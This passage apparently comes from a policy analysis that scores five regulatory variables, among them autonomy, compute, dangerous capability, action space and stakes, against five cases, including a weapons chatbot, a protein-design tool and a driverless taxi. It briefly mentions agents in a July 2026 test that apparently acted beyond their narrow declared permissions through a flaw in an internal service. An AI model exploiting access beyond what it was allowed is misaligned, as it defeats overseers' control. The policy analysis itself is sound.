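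- Autonomy covers systems that act for long periods without anyone's approval.
- Training compute covers models above 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Dangerous capability covers systems that, in tests, can help substantially with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks.
- Action space covers systems whose declared tools and permissions let them act on people, money or outside computers.
- Stakes covers systems whose intended use could kill people if something went wrong.

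An asterisk marks a score that depends on a judgement.

| Variable | Weapons chatbot | Protein-design tool | Driverless taxi | Nuclear retaliation | July 2026 agents | Dangers missed (of 4) | Harmless systems caught (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Missed | Missed | Caught | Covered* | Covered | 2 | 1 |
| Training compute | Covered* | Missed | Left alone* | Missed | Covered* | 2 | 0 |
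| Dangerous capability | Covered | Covered* | Left alone | Missed* | Covered | 1 | 0 |
| Action space | Missed | Missed | Caught | Covered | Missed* | 3 | 1 |
| Stakes | Missed* | Missed* | Caught | Covered | Missed* | 3 | 1 |

A rule based on autonomy covers the nuclear system because the system would wait for years without asking anyone. If the rule measured autonomy only by counting actions, it would miss this system, leaving three dangers uncovered.

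The compute scores are based on the assumptions that the chatbot and the July agents ran on models above the threshold and that the taxi's driving software took less compute to train. The first is likely for leading models, but developers rarely publish the figures. A model below the threshold would not be covered even if it gave the same help. The protein-design tool is more clearly below the threshold, since even Evo 2, an unusually large biological model with 40 billion parameters, took only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

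A rule based on dangerous capability would cover the protein-design tool only if regulators tested specialised tools as well as general-purpose models. The company frameworks mostly concern general-purpose models, and a rule with that scope would miss both the protein-design tool and the nuclear system. It would miss the nuclear system because launching a missile on a signal takes no skill that a test of AI ability would detect. Someone could call the launch itself a dangerous capability, but that would be a judgement about access and stakes.

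A rule based on action space misses the July agents because their declared permissions were narrow. An inspector who had found the flaw in OpenAI's internal service would have scored them differently. The stakes rule does badly because it considers only intended use. The chatbot is meant to answer questions, the design tool is meant to develop medicines, and the agents were taking a test. A rule based on the worst possible outcome would cover all four dangers, but the regulator would first have to know that outcome, and the purpose of a regulatory variable is to provide a measurable sign of it.

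Classifying the taxi as harmless is also a judgement, based on Waymo's crash record. Treating the chatbot as dangerous is an assumption, because the laboratory evidence is unsettled.

No single variable covers all four dangers. Capability comes closest. A rule for systems that qualify on either capability or one of autonomy, action space and stakes would cover the nuclear system, but it would also cover the taxi. Autonomy and training compute together would miss only the protein-design tool. These counts give every case equal weight, and a different five cases could change how the variables rank. For example, none of the five involves a mediocre agent that someone leaves running for months with access to a bank's money. A test of dangerous capabilities would probably miss that agent, while autonomy and action space would both cover it.
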